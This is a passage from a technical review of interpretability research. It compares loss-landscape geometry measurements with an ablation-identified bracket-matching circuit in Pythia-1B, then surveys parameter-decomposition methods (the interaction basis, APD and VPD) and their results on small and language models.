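The choice of simulator limits the result even for Turing machines. Murfet and Troiani describe a universal machine that recognises part of a program and looks up the answer instead of running that part. The structure of the skipped part would then not affect the loss.

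## Pythia-1B: a bracket-matching circuit compared with the geometry

The rules a trained language model follows are not known in advance, so researchers need a mechanism identified by other means to check its geometry against. Ji and colleagues provided one in November 2026 for Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights. They used interventions alone to find a circuit that matches brackets, then measured the loss around every component. They asked whether ablating the components with the highest geometric estimates does the most damage, and whether the estimates and the damage change at the same times during training.

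### A task with exact intermediate values

The inputs are strings of correctly nested brackets, such as ( [ ] ), mostly with four bracket types and at most 16 brackets open at once. Ji and colleagues score the model's prediction wherever the next token is a closing bracket. A simple algorithm solves the task by keeping a list called a stack. Each opening bracket adds its type to the stack, and each closing bracket removes the latest entry. The correct closing bracket always matches the latest entry. After ( [ ] ( the stack holds two round brackets, so only a round bracket can close next. The algorithm also gives exact values for the nesting depth and the distance back to the latest unmatched opening bracket.

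Pythia-1B predicts the correct closing bracket at 59.5% of the scored positions. In 77% of its errors it predicts an opening bracket, which is usually a legal continuation. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

A stack variable could be readable from the model's activations without the model using it. In layer 2 of Pythia-1B, a probe (a linear formula fitted to read a variable from activations) predicts nesting depth with an R² of 0.864 before the model has been trained. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on bracket strings and could also read depth from their activations. In the harder versions of the task, deleting the directions that carried depth had no effect on accuracy. When they stopped the second layer from attending to the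 matching opening bracket, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point when they blocked a random token. Further interventions suggested that the depth directions help determine where the attention head attends, so a model may use these directions even if deleting them doesn't reduce accuracy.

### Twenty-six components in five stages

Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and an MLP, which makes 144 components. Ji and colleagues ablated each one separately. They also started from an ablated model and restored the most helpful remaining component at each step until the model recovered 80% of its normal contrast. The contrast is the logit of the correct closing bracket minus that of one incorrect closing bracket. They then used attention patterns, probes and path patching to propose a role for each component.

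| Stage | Components | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layer 0 MLP and all eight layer 0 heads | Encode the current token |
| 2 | MLPs of layers 1 to 5; heads 1:1, 2:1 and 2:5 | Update the stack |
| 3 | Heads 7:2, 7:4, 7:5, 9:4 and 14:1 | Read which bracket type is needed |
| 4 | Layer 11 MLP | Turn the type into a closing bracket |
| 5 | MLPs of layers 13 to 15 | Shape the final prediction |

To test these roles, they fitted a 24-dimensional subspace of activations that holds the contents of the stack. Each of six stack positions has one direction for whether it is filled and three that distinguish the four bracket types. Removing this subspace from the outputs of the eight components in stage 2 reduced accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%, so the drop is specific to the stack subspace. In a similar test on 15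 components, they removed the three directions that separate the closing brackets in the output, and accuracy fell to 39.3%.

The stack is spread across stage 2. Removing its subspace from the layer 3 MLP alone lowers accuracy by 18.7 percentage points. Removing it from only the layer 1 MLP lowers accuracy by 2.5 points, and removing it from only the layer 2 MLP raises accuracy slightly. Removing it from all eight components lowers accuracy by 46.6 points. The last three MLPs partly counteract the answer, as some components do in studies of self-repair, and deleting the answer directions from any one of these MLPs raises accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 points.

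The list of 26 components is incomplete, since it omits seven of the 15 in the answer test. Components' roles also change during training. On strings with two bracket types, ablating head 7:4 lowers the contrast by 0.28 at step 1,000 but raises it by 0.24 at step 32,000. Ji and colleagues still treat the same 26 components as the circuit at every checkpoint, so some may not yet have had their listed roles at the earlier checkpoints.

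### How far standard sampling moves the weights

For an LLC estimate to describe the trained model, the SGLD draws should stay close enough to preserve its predictions. Ji and colleagues checked this for five components and for the whole model at four checkpoints.

In their own first sweep of the model, the median chain ended 4.76 times the root-mean-square (RMS) size of the weights in its matrix away from its starting point. Most of this movement was noise. Each SGLD step adds noise with standard deviation √η, where η is the step size, so noise alone moves a weight by about √(ηs) after s steps. For a single head, η was 0.000025 and s was 160, which gives 0.063. Across all components, the movement from noise alone was typically 2.6 times the RMS weight size. At each step, the push from the loss was about 100,000 times smaller than the noise.

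When all the weights of the final model varied, the average loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 nats to 10.56. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.83.

The settings of a standard software library did no better. Depending on the step size, the chains moved the weights by 2.96 or 6.88 times their typical size, and none ended at weights that preserved the predictions. With the smaller step, the loss gradient had a visible effect, but it trained the model further on the small set of test strings, so the loss fell below its starting value and most of the estimates were negative. Holding the weights close enough would take a spring of strength γ ≈ 700,000, and the loss would then hardly influence the draws.

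These measurements cover only Pythia-1B, but the same question applies to smaller models. Wang and colleagues set γ to 200 for the heads of their two-layer transformer. If the loss had no effect, this setting would let each weight move by about 1/√200, or 0.07. Whether that counts as close depends on the size of the weights and on how the predictions change.

### Measuring where predictions are preserved

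For their main measurements, Ji and colleagues displaced one component at a time and expressed each movement as a fraction of the typical weight in its matrix. Their loss is

K(u) = average over inputs of KL( p₀ ‖ p_u )

where p₀ is the checkpoint's own prediction and p_u is the prediction after a displacement u. This is the language-model form of the behavioural loss that Bushnaq and colleagues proposed, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum.

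A displacement qualifies only if the divergence K is at most 0.02 nats, the ordinary loss changes by at most 0.1 nats, and accuracy changes by at most 2 percentage points. No matrix may move by more than half its typical weight. The same conditions must hold at half and a quarter of the displacement.

Suppose the weights move in random directions, with each coordinate typically changing by r. Averaged over directions, the loss is

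K̄(r) = A·r² + B·r⁴ + smaller terms

The r³ terms cancel because every direction is paired with its opposite. A is half the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which adds up the curvature in all directions. B is the quartic coefficient. A loss that rises only as the fourth power contributes to B but not to A, so B can register something that second derivatives miss. To isolate it, they compare two distances:

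B ≈ ( K̄(r) − 4·K̄(r/2) ) / (¾·r⁴)

Halving r divides the quadratic term by four, so the subtraction removes that term exactly.

The loss was almost purely quadratic inside the region. The average loss typically differed from its Fisher approximation by 0.04% at r = 0.025 and by 2.5% at r = 0.2.

### A sum of curvatures or a count of directions

For a quadratic loss, the earlier formula for a sampler with a spring gives each direction's contribution to the LLC estimate. This contribution depends on the sampler's settings only through τr², where τ is the inverse temperature and 1/r² is the strength of the spring. For example, directions with curvatures of 1 and 100 contribute about 0.0005 and 0.045 when τr² = 0.001, but each contributes almost exactly ½ when τr² = 1,000. The estimate is therefore roughly proportional to the sum of the curvatures when τr² is very small, and close to half the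 number of constrained directions when it is very large. Ji and colleagues call the second result the large-temperature count, although a large τ means a low temperature.

They calculated the Fisher spectrum, the full list of curvatures, for all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. This gives the quadratic part of the estimate at any setting without sampling. The count never levelled off as τr² increased. Around τr² = 10⁶ it was growing about fourfold for each tenfold increase, and it grew faster beyond that. The directions evidently don't divide into constrained and free ones, so the count depends on the chosen precision rather than settling at a single coefficient.

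At τr² = 10,000, the quartic correction typically made up 0.032% of the LLC estimate, so at this scale the estimate contains almost nothing beyond the Fisher information.

This does not rule out important degeneracy elsewhere. Almost any smooth loss is close to quadratic in a small enough region, and the conditions on the predictions keep this region small. The average also covers random directions in all of a component's weights, about 2.1 million weights for a head and 33.6 million for an MLP. A few unusual directions, such as the dead directions that Shirodkar searched for, would barely affect that average.

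### Ranking the finished model's components

At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues sampled each component with a Metropolis method, which rejects some moves so that the draws follow the intended distribution. They compared the resulting LLC estimates with the damage from replacing each component's output with zero, measured by the same divergence on the same inputs. The rank correlation (1 for identical orderings, about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.64 across all components, 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLPs.

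The settings, r = 0.1 and τ = 1,000, put the estimate near the end of the range where it adds up curvatures. Its ranking correlated with that of the Fisher trace at 0.997. The 0.64 could therefore equally be described as a result about the Fisher trace, which needs no sampling from a posterior.

The correlation also depends on the units used to measure changes to the weights. It rose to 0.86 when every weight could move by the same absolute amount, instead of in proportion to its matrix. The model, inputs and ablations were the same in both cases.

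### Changes during training

The comparison over training uses 148 checkpoints because Ji and colleagues used the other six to choose their settings. After removing what the model's overall loss, weight scale and training step could explain, they correlated the change in a geometric quantity between neighbouring checkpoints with the change in ablation damage for each component. For the Fisher trace, the median correlation was 0.51, and 97% of the components had a positive correlation.

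Much of this agreement reflects a trend common to the whole model. The Fisher traces of different components rise and fall together, with a median correlation of 0.91 between pairs. A component's Fisher trace has a correlation of 0.50 with the typical ablation damage across all components, almost the same as the median of 0.51 with its own ablation damage. The correlation with the ablation damage of another component chosen at random is 0.26. Some of the agreement is specific to individual components, since 82% of them matched their own ablations better than they typically matched those of others, but the median of 0.51 overstates how much.

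Two other quantities, the large-temperature count and the gain Fisher, are more specific. The gain Fisher measures how sensitive the predictions are to the size of a component's output. If the output is multiplied by 1 + g, the divergence for small g is about ½g² times the gain Fisher. The table gives median correlations between changes; those for the count and the gain Fisher also control for the Fisher trace.

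| Quantity | With the component's own ablation | With the typical ablation | Own ablation, 26 circuit components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Large-temperature count | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 |

The count correlates fairly well with ablation damage outside the circuit (0.47), but hardly at all within it. Ji and colleagues suggest that a circuit component becomes more important by having a larger effect along directions that the data already constrain. They illustrate this with a model that outputs a normally distributed number with variance 1 and mean sθ, where θ is 1 after training. Setting θ to zero causes a divergence of s²/2, which is 0.005 for s = 0.1 and 50 for s = 10. The learning coefficient of θ is ½ for any positive s, because it counts constraints and need not grow with the size of an effect.

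A component's Fisher trace can also change when weights elsewhere in the model change. Hybrid models built from pairs of checkpoints were used to measure this, with the component's own weights, the earlier layers and the later layers each taken from either checkpoint. Later layers (with the rest of the component's own layer) accounted for 44% of the changes, earlier layers for 35%, and the component's own weights for 21%. The Fisher traces rose late in training because the components' inputs changed, while changes in their own weights would have lowered the traces slightly. A change in the measured geometry of a head therefore doesn't show that training has changed the head itself.

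### Eight heads with overlapping roles

The eight heads in layer 0 compensate for one another when one is removed. At step 32,000, removing all eight lowers the contrast by 2.80, but the drops from removing them one at a time add up to only 0.08. By the end of training, removing all eight lowers it by 1.56, and the individual drops add up to 1.33.

Ji and colleagues summed the Fisher traces of the eight heads and compared changes in the total with changes in the damage caused by ablation. The correlation was 0.71 with the summed damage from ablating each head alone, but only 0.03 with the damage from ablating them together. The gap is exaggerated because the first figure measures damage by divergence and the second by contrast. When both use contrast, the correlations are 0.22 and 0.03, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. The correlation with joint damage is still weak, but it is less clear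 that the total tracks damage from single ablations any better.

The Fisher trace cannot detect redundancy because the trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace for the whole group therefore always equals the total for its members, however much their roles overlap.

In principle, the joint learning coefficient can reveal redundancy that single ablations and the Fisher matrix miss. Consider a network that outputs a + b − ab, with both weights trained to 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. If u and v are the weights' displacements from 1, the output is 1 − uv and the squared error is u²v². This is the crossing from the two-weight examples, where each weight alone has coefficient 0 and the pair has ½.

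The joint LLC estimate for the eight heads was 3.90, which is 5.8% below the sum of their individual estimates, 4.14. With a quadratic loss, the joint estimate should be below the sum when components constrain some of the same outputs, as two weights do when they are added together. The gap is well outside the sampling error but small compared with the redundancy seen in the ablations at earlier checkpoints. At these settings the estimate is close to a sum of curvatures, so it could hardly have shown a larger gap.

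### Pairs that interact

Ji and colleagues also looked for interactions between pairs of components, again by scaling their outputs. They measured the part of the model's response that appears only when both outputs change. The squared size of this part is the interaction curvature.

One of their examples has eight possible outputs, one for each combination of x, y and z, where each is 1 or −1. The logits are ax + by + κabz, where a and b are the changes to two components and κ sets how strongly the changes interact. Near a = b = 0, the Fisher matrix is the same for every κ, but the interaction curvature is κ². Setting both a and b to −1 produces a divergence that exceeds the sum of their separate effects by ln cosh κ, which is 0 for κ = 0 and 0.43 for κ = 1.

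The example proves that local geometry can contain information about interactions that is missing from both the Fisher matrix and the learning coefficient, which is 1 for every κ.

In Pythia-1B the effect was weak. The researchers matched 43 pairs from the circuit with 43 control pairs. For each pair, they measured the damage from ablating both members together, minus the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. They then correlated this difference with the interaction curvature over training, controlling for the Fisher matrix. On three independent sets of strings, the median correlations were 0.14 to 0.16 for circuit pairs and about 0.05 for control pairs. The result for circuit pairs stayed above zero in every resampling test, so it is probably not noise. But 28 of the 43 circuit pairs consist of two layer 0 heads, so the median mostly describes one redundant group. A correlation of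 0.16 is also too low for a researcher to identify which particular pairs work together.

### Brackets in ordinary text

On brackets that occur in natural text, the correlation between the LLC estimates and ablation damage at the final checkpoint fell from 0.64 to 0.16. Among the heads it was −0.18.

Ji and colleagues point out that they identified the circuit only on artificial strings. It is still relevant to natural text, where removing the stack subspace lowers accuracy from 83.6% to 58.2%, although the natural-text sample has only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings. The strength of the ablations doesn't explain the fall, since the correlation is 0.19 even when each output is moved only 1% of the way to zero.

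What the divergence measures may explain part of the difference. When the researchers considered only the relative probabilities of the closing brackets, the typical LLC estimate fell to 68% of its previous value on artificial strings and to 0.06% on natural text. Nearly all the sensitivity measured on natural text is therefore to something other than the choice of closing bracket. But the ablation scores used the same full divergence, so this alone can't explain why the two rankings disagree. Letting all weights move by the same absolute amount raises the correlation on natural text to 0.56, so the conclusion again depends on the units.

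### Causal roles or ordinary curvature

Ji and colleagues conclude that the geometry and the circuit correspond term by term. They say the Fisher trace follows the general trend of causal effects in the model, while the gain Fisher and the large-temperature count follow a component's own role. The main results for the Fisher trace were almost the same on a separate set of strings. A shared trend does not fully explain the count's correlation of 0.40.

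The results better fit a more modest interpretation, because the strongest correlation, 0.97, belongs to the gain Fisher, which describes a component's output rather than the freedom of its weights. Zero ablation sets g to −1, which is the far end of the line along which the gain Fisher measures the initial curvature. The high correlation therefore shows that the effect of slightly reducing an output predicts the damage from removing it. This is useful, but it doesn't test singular learning theory. Once the gain Fisher is among the controls, the Fisher trace's correlation with ablation drops from 0.51 to 0.07. The researchers say the gain Fisher needs no replacement value, but shrinking an output towards zero already treats zero as the reference point.

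Earlier work on smaller models seems to support the opposite conclusion. Hoogland and colleagues studied a transformer trained to do linear regression from examples in its input. Its LLC and the curvature of its loss sometimes moved in opposite directions during training, and the curvature measures showed only one of the four stage boundaries found with the LLC. Wang and colleagues found tentative evidence that refined LLCs contain information that the trace of the Hessian does not.

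Second derivatives alone could explain these differences. Hoogland and colleagues used the trace and the largest eigenvalues, which depend mostly on the steepest directions, whereas an LLC estimate can give much more weight to shallow ones. In Pythia-1B, the Fisher trace and the large-temperature count behave very differently within the circuit, although both come from the same Fisher matrix. A fairer comparison for the smaller models would set the LLC against the whole spectrum of curvatures, at the same temperature and spring strength.

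The earlier estimates might also reflect the loss further from the trained weights. In Pythia-1B, the quartic coefficient had a correlation of 0.50 with the estimates from the wide-ranging SGLD sweep after controlling for the Fisher trace, while the Fisher trace itself had almost no correlation with them. The sweep's estimates also rose as the model came to represent the distance to the latest unmatched bracket (correlation 0.46), which the local measurements did not track. But for changes between neighbouring checkpoints the correlation was only 0.02, so the sweep could not show when that representation formed.

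Ji and colleagues hope that geometry could show when and where a mechanism forms during training. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have so far matched changes in the LLC to known events only afterwards, and have not predicted a transition. The Pythia-1B study also compares changes over the same interval, so it doesn't test whether the geometry gives advance warning.

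## A 67-million-parameter model divided into parameter components

The measurements on Pythia-1B used attention heads and MLPs as the components because the architecture already divides the model that way. If the model's mechanisms cut across those boundaries, more accurate measurements of each head would still describe the wrong parts. Some researchers have therefore looked for better parts, first by changing the coordinates of a network's activations and later by dividing the weights.

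### Coordinates that remove slack

In 2024 Bushnaq and colleagues proposed the interaction basis, a change of coordinates in each layer that removes two of the three kinds of slack they had described, dependent activations and dependent gradients. They start from the second derivatives of the behavioural loss, which depend on how the output responds to each weight. That response is the activation that feeds the weight multiplied by the output's gradient with respect to the sum that the weight contributes to. If these two factors vary independently, and the layers are also independent of each other, the second derivatives for each layer split into two smaller matrices. One describes how the activations vary together and the other how the gradients do. Shirodkar's search for dead directions begins with a similar pair of matrices.

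The change of coordinates then takes two steps in each layer:

1. Find the principal components of the activations, drop any direction in which they never vary, and rescale the others to equal variance.
2. In these new coordinates, collect the gradients of the network's outputs over all the data. Drop any direction in which the gradient is always zero, and rotate the rest so that the gradients along different axes are uncorrelated.

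Suppose three neurons have activations x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the network outputs x₁. The first step drops one direction and leaves the coordinates (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The output depends equally on both, so its gradient always points halfway between their axes. The second step keeps only that direction, and the coordinate along it is x₁.

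The interaction basis does not depend on how training mixed the neurons. If an invertible matrix mixes a layer's activations and the next layer undoes the mixture, the basis stays the same, except that its axes may be reversed. When two directions matter equally, the basis is not unique, because any rotation between them is equally good. This solves the problem of the linear network whose neurons could carry either x₁ and x₂ or two mixtures of them.

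The interaction basis derives from singular learning theory but uses only part of it. Bushnaq and colleagues adopt the idea that degeneracy hides a network's structure, but they use only second derivatives, which don't capture higher-order degeneracy. They also call their independence assumptions strong.

### Results on images and language

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a variant that uses gradients of the next layer's coordinates instead of gradients of the final output. "Local" refers to the neighbouring layer, not to a region of weight space. The method starts at the last layer and works backwards.

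To measure how strongly coordinate j in one layer affects coordinate i in the next, they use integrated gradients:

A_ij(x) = f_j(x) · ∫₀¹ ∂F_i/∂z_j (α·f(x)) dα

f(x) is the list of the first layer's coordinates on input x, z is the list of values fed into the next layer, and F_i calculates coordinate i from z. The integral averages the gradient as all the activations grow together from zero to their actual values. The researchers measured the strength of each connection as the root-mean-square of A_ij over the data, then removed the weakest connections until performance fell. Their baseline was plain principal component analysis (PCA), which ignores gradients.

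The results were mixed on five small transformers trained to add modulo 113. Across the five models, the middle layer had about 14 irrelevant directions in the PCA coordinates and only three in the new ones. In the new coordinates, the connections across the attention layer were sparser in all five models, but those across the MLP were sparser in only three. Such transformers represent numbers as waves of several frequencies, so a good coordinate should carry a single frequency. The two sets had the same number of single-frequency coordinates in three models, PCA had slightly more in one (16 against 14), and the new set had more in the other (13 against 5).

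The image classifiers gave clearer results. These were small networks with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, trained to sort photographs into ten categories. The new coordinates had sparser connections in every layer of all five networks, and keeping 25 connections between each pair of layers preserved almost all the accuracy. In each layer, one direction separated animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread this distinction over several. When the researchers set that direction to its average value for the image's true group, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This shows that later layers use the direction to tell the two groups apart. It doesn't mean the classifier improved, because the change gave the network information about the image's true group.

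The method did not help with language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but most of the others had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but its weaker responses fit no simple description. Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80% to 95% of the connections for a rise in loss of 0.1, but they could remove nearly as many using PCA coordinates. They found no modules. In TinyStories-1M, a model with a million weights, the connections were consistently sparser than with PCA. They had used more data to compute the gradients for this model, so GPT-2 small might also have done better with more data, but they judged that even a similar gain would not make it understandable.

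They suspect superposition is the cause, because a change of coordinates can find no more directions than a layer has dimensions. Apollo Research, where they did this work, calls the outcome "mostly a negative result". Apollo had left superposition out to test the simplest version of the theory and to try something different from other groups.

### Features of the activations, features of the model

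Sparse autoencoders and other methods that examine each layer's activations in isolation may find patterns that describe the activations well but that the model does not use. The interaction basis uses gradients to address this problem, although it failed on language models.

Suppose a layer of ten ReLU neurons approximates x² as a weighted sum of its activations, and the next layer uses only that sum. Nothing in the activations distinguishes the direction defined by those weights. PCA or an autoencoder would return several directions, probably none of them the one that gives x². But the gradient of the output with respect to the activations always points along that direction.

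Activations also reflect patterns in the data. If a model's two inputs always fall on a complicated curve, its activations will reflect that curve even if the model processes the inputs independently.

Sparsity can also mislead by favouring a description that the model does not use. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An autoencoder with four features can give each combination its own feature, so that only one is active at a time. Describing colour and shape separately would need two active features, so the pressure for sparsity favours the combinations. If three colours and three shapes were present at once and all their combinations counted, there would be nine active combinations but only six separate features. Sparsity would then favour the separate features, whether or not later layers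 used them.

One reply is that researchers can test a feature by changing it and watching the output. Another is that a translation into human concepts is useful even when it doesn't match the model's own division. Someone who learns that a model represents red squares, for example, has learned something about colour and shape. But the individual neurons also contain all the information, and few people find a list of neuron activations useful. If researchers can identify the right features only by studying what later layers do with them, that study is much of the work of finding them.

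A classifier's weights could show exactly how it separates group A from group B without showing what the groups are, and the classifier's safety may depend on what they are. Any account of the weights therefore still has to refer to the data. The examples against activation methods are invented, so they show how those methods can fail, but not how often they do.

### Pieces that add up to the weights

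Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, divided up the weights directly. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all of a network's weights as one long list θ and looks for parameter components that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component is a vector with as many entries as θ, so it can include weights from any neuron in any layer. If a network stored the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers, one component should contain them all. Removing that component should change the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

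Training adjusts the components to reduce three losses:

1. The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the sum of the components and the original weights.
2. For the minimality loss, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on each input. It keeps only the components with the largest contributions and penalises any difference from the original output.
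3. The simplicity loss penalises active components whose weight matrices have high rank. A rank-one matrix reads a single direction and writes a single direction. Since rank cannot change gradually, the loss uses a smooth substitute, the sum of the singular values raised to a power below 1.

The first test shows how this avoids the limit on the interaction basis. A small network represents five features in two dimensions using a 2 × 5 weight matrix. A singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, finds at most two pieces. APD found five, one for each feature. Their directions almost exactly matched the matrix's columns, but their magnitudes were about 10% too small. A layer can therefore have more features than dimensions and still divide into fewer pieces than it has weights, in this case five pieces for ten weights.

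In another test, the network spreads each calculation across two layers. It receives 100 inputs and has to return xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each input xᵢ. It has 50 neurons, 25 in each of two MLPs, so the 100 calculations have to share them. Braun and colleagues compared the neurons the original network uses for each calculation with those in the corresponding component. The match was close, and the components included neurons from both layers.

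The method did not separate the calculations perfectly. More components handled two calculations than in a similar network with all 50 neurons in one layer, and some calculations needed several components. One cause is that the method activates a fixed number of components for each batch of inputs, even when fewer inputs are active. The task also specifies 100 separate calculations to look for, an advantage researchers don't have with language models.

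APD needed too many computing resources for larger networks. Ten thousand full-length components for a network with 28 million weights would require storing 280 billion numbers. The method also needed extensive tuning, and Braun and colleagues considered it suitable only for toy models.

### Testing which pieces a prediction needs

The next version, stochastic parameter decomposition, needed less computation because it used rank-one pieces of single weight matrices. It also trained a separate network to predict which pieces are needed for each token, and tested the predictions by removing random amounts of the other pieces. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) added a search for the most damaging removals and applied the resulting method to a complete language model. They developed this method, which they call adversarial parameter decomposition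 (VPD), at the interpretability company Goodfire.

VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

where each term U_c V_cᵀ is a subcomponent that reads the direction V_c and writes the direction U_c. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. For each token, the separate network gives every subcomponent an importance g_c between 0 and 1. A mask m_c then multiplies the subcomponent and can take any value from g_c to 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 has to stay, and one with importance 0 can stay, shrink or disappear.

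| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the predictions under random masks |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the predictions under harmful masks found by gradient search |
| Importance minimality | High importance for many subcomponents on the same token |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens |
| Remainder size | A large Δ |

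VPD's masks have to preserve the model's predictions whichever combination of unimportant subcomponents they remove. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a token's logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed all the unimportant subcomponents together could classify both as unimportant. VPD also covers the removal of only one, which shifts the logit by 5, so it has to classify both as important. This reveals the kind of offsetting effect that made single ablations hard to interpret.

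Spare copies remain a problem for VPD. In the earlier example of a network that outputs a + b − ab, either weight is enough on its own. VPD's rule would accept either one as important, so the rule does not determine where the function is located.

### Ten thousand subcomponents

The model has 67 million weights, and each of its four layers has six attention heads and an MLP. Braun and colleagues decomposed 24 matrices, which contain about 28 million of the weights, and left out the tables that convert between tokens and vectors. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 stayed in use, and processing a token required an average of 205.

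Allowing more subcomponents did not increase the number in use, whereas the transcoders used for comparison split their features more finely when given room for more. Transcoders are small networks that imitate an MLP using features, only a few of which are active at a time.

Storing two vectors for each of the 38,912 subcomponents takes 60 to 150 million numbers, two to five times the number of weights. Full-length components would require far more, although the adversarial masks add a gradient search to the training.

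Braun and colleagues measured how well the subcomponents alone, without the remainder Δ, reproduce the model. The last column gives the fraction of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
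| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With a threshold of 0.1, the probability of the correct token typically falls by about a fifth. The model had reached this lower level of performance after about a ninth of its training, so the selected subcomponents miss most of what it learned later.

The adversarial test shows a more serious weakness. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.84 after 80 steps and 25.3 after 160. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents are therefore essential to the model. Braun and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches may not be desirable, but the decomposition does appear less faithful the longer the search runs.

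Under the usual training objectives, VPD reproduced the model better than transcoders with the same number of active pieces. That advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objective, but the transcoders' performance then fell more than VPD's when they were tested on a different one. VPD's subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder features in a test where a language model had to pick out the one text that did not activate a given subcomponent or feature, once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

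### Small circuits that leave out most of the work

After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. In one of two searches for the subcomponents behind this prediction, Braun and colleagues looked for any small set that gave the right answer. They found six, which formed two routes. One carries information about "princess" through attention in the last layer, and the other favours pronouns after "lost". When they marked only these six as important and scaled every subcomponent by its importance, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

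These six subcomponents are an incomplete explanation, because the probability fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masks. When the search also required the selected subcomponents to withstand such masks, it kept 150, and the probability under attack was 0.443. The six can produce the answer, but they do not suppress the computations that lead to other answers. Braun and colleagues think that many published circuits have the same fault, because most circuit searches do not use adversarial tests.

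The model also closes brackets, as Pythia-1B does. After "< u , v" it predicts ">" with probability 0.547. Removing one subcomponent from the last MLP lowers this to 0.158, removing one from the second-to-last MLP lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. Much of the lost probability goes to other closing marks. On this prompt, the two subcomponents seem to specify the type of bracket, while other parts of the model represent that something is open. The search again kept more than 150 subcomponents, so these two are only part of the mechanism.

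### One attention pattern in several heads

The main previous-token head in this model, 1:1, gives the previous token about 60% of its attention on average, but other heads in the same layer also attend to recent tokens. VPD traces much of this behaviour to one pair of subcomponents.

A head decides where to attend by comparing a query from the current position with keys from other positions. If subcomponent c belongs to the query matrix and c′ to the key matrix, the pair adds

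(V_c · x_t) · (U_cʰ · R_τ U_c′ʰ) · (V_c′ · x_s)

to head h's score for attending from position t to position s. Here x_t and x_s are the normalised residual streams at the two positions, and U_cʰ is the part of U_c that belongs to head h. R_τ is a rotation that depends on the distance τ between the positions. The first and last factors are the same for every head, and only the middle factor differs. A single pair of subcomponents can therefore produce a similar pattern in several heads.

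This pair is important on more than 96% of tokens. Its middle factor is largest at short distances in head 1:1 and several others. When Braun and colleagues ablated query subcomponents one at a time, only the one in this pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Subtracting the pair's contribution from the attention scores removed that attention in every head that had shown much of it.

The evidence for a distributed mechanism comes from these interventions. VPD decomposes the matrices of all six heads together, so finding a subcomponent with weights in several heads proves little. The heads also seem to read different information from the recent tokens, so they are probably not copies of one another.

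Other behaviours are more concentrated. A query subcomponent that responds to verbs such as "is" in "there is" and "it is" has most of its weight in head 1:3 and nearly all the rest in 1:5.

A VPD subcomponent can span attention heads but not layers, because it belongs to a single matrix. A mechanism that crosses layers, like those in the toy network, therefore appears as several subcomponents, which someone then has to group. Braun and colleagues provide a clustering method for this but rarely used it, because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own.

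### An edit without further training

Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes an edit to a subcomponent that detects the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":(". The researchers replaced the direction the subcomponent writes with the one that makes the model predict the letter "o", so the edited model completes emoticons as shocked faces. The edit needed no training, though finding the subcomponent had required training the whole decomposition.

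Editing caused about as little unintended change elsewhere as fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights by further training, but fine-tuning performed better overall. This was the first editing method the researchers tried, so others may do better.

The edit is weaker evidence about where the model recognises emoticons, because ROME could change a fact at almost any layer, whether or not causal tracing pointed there. A stricter test would be to make the same change to other subcomponents that respond to the same characters and check whether those edits work less well or do more damage. The researchers did choose the subcomponent for what it appeared to do and could predict the result, which counts in VPD's favour.

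### Degeneracy on one input at a time

APD and VPD focus on parameters, as singular learning theory does, but they do not derive from it, and neither estimates a learning coefficient or samples from a local posterior. In the 2025 paper, Braun and colleagues name research on degeneracy, including singular learning theory, as an inspiration. They explain that if removing a component does not change the output on some input, the weights are degenerate in that component's direction for that input.

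The learning coefficient measures degeneracy over the whole data distribution, and most components have little of it because each matters on some inputs. A refined LLC can measure degeneracy on part of the data, but the experimenter has to choose that part, whereas parameter decomposition finds the inputs on which each component matters. Parameter decomposition also allows larger changes to the weights, since its masks can remove a subcomponent entirely, while the local posterior is meant to stay close to the trained weights.

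APD's simplicity loss depends on the rank of each layer's matrices, so the same calculation may count as more complex when spread over two layers than when it occupies one. Braun and colleagues speculate that some version of the refined LLC could measure simplicity without this bias.

### Parts found by coarse-graining

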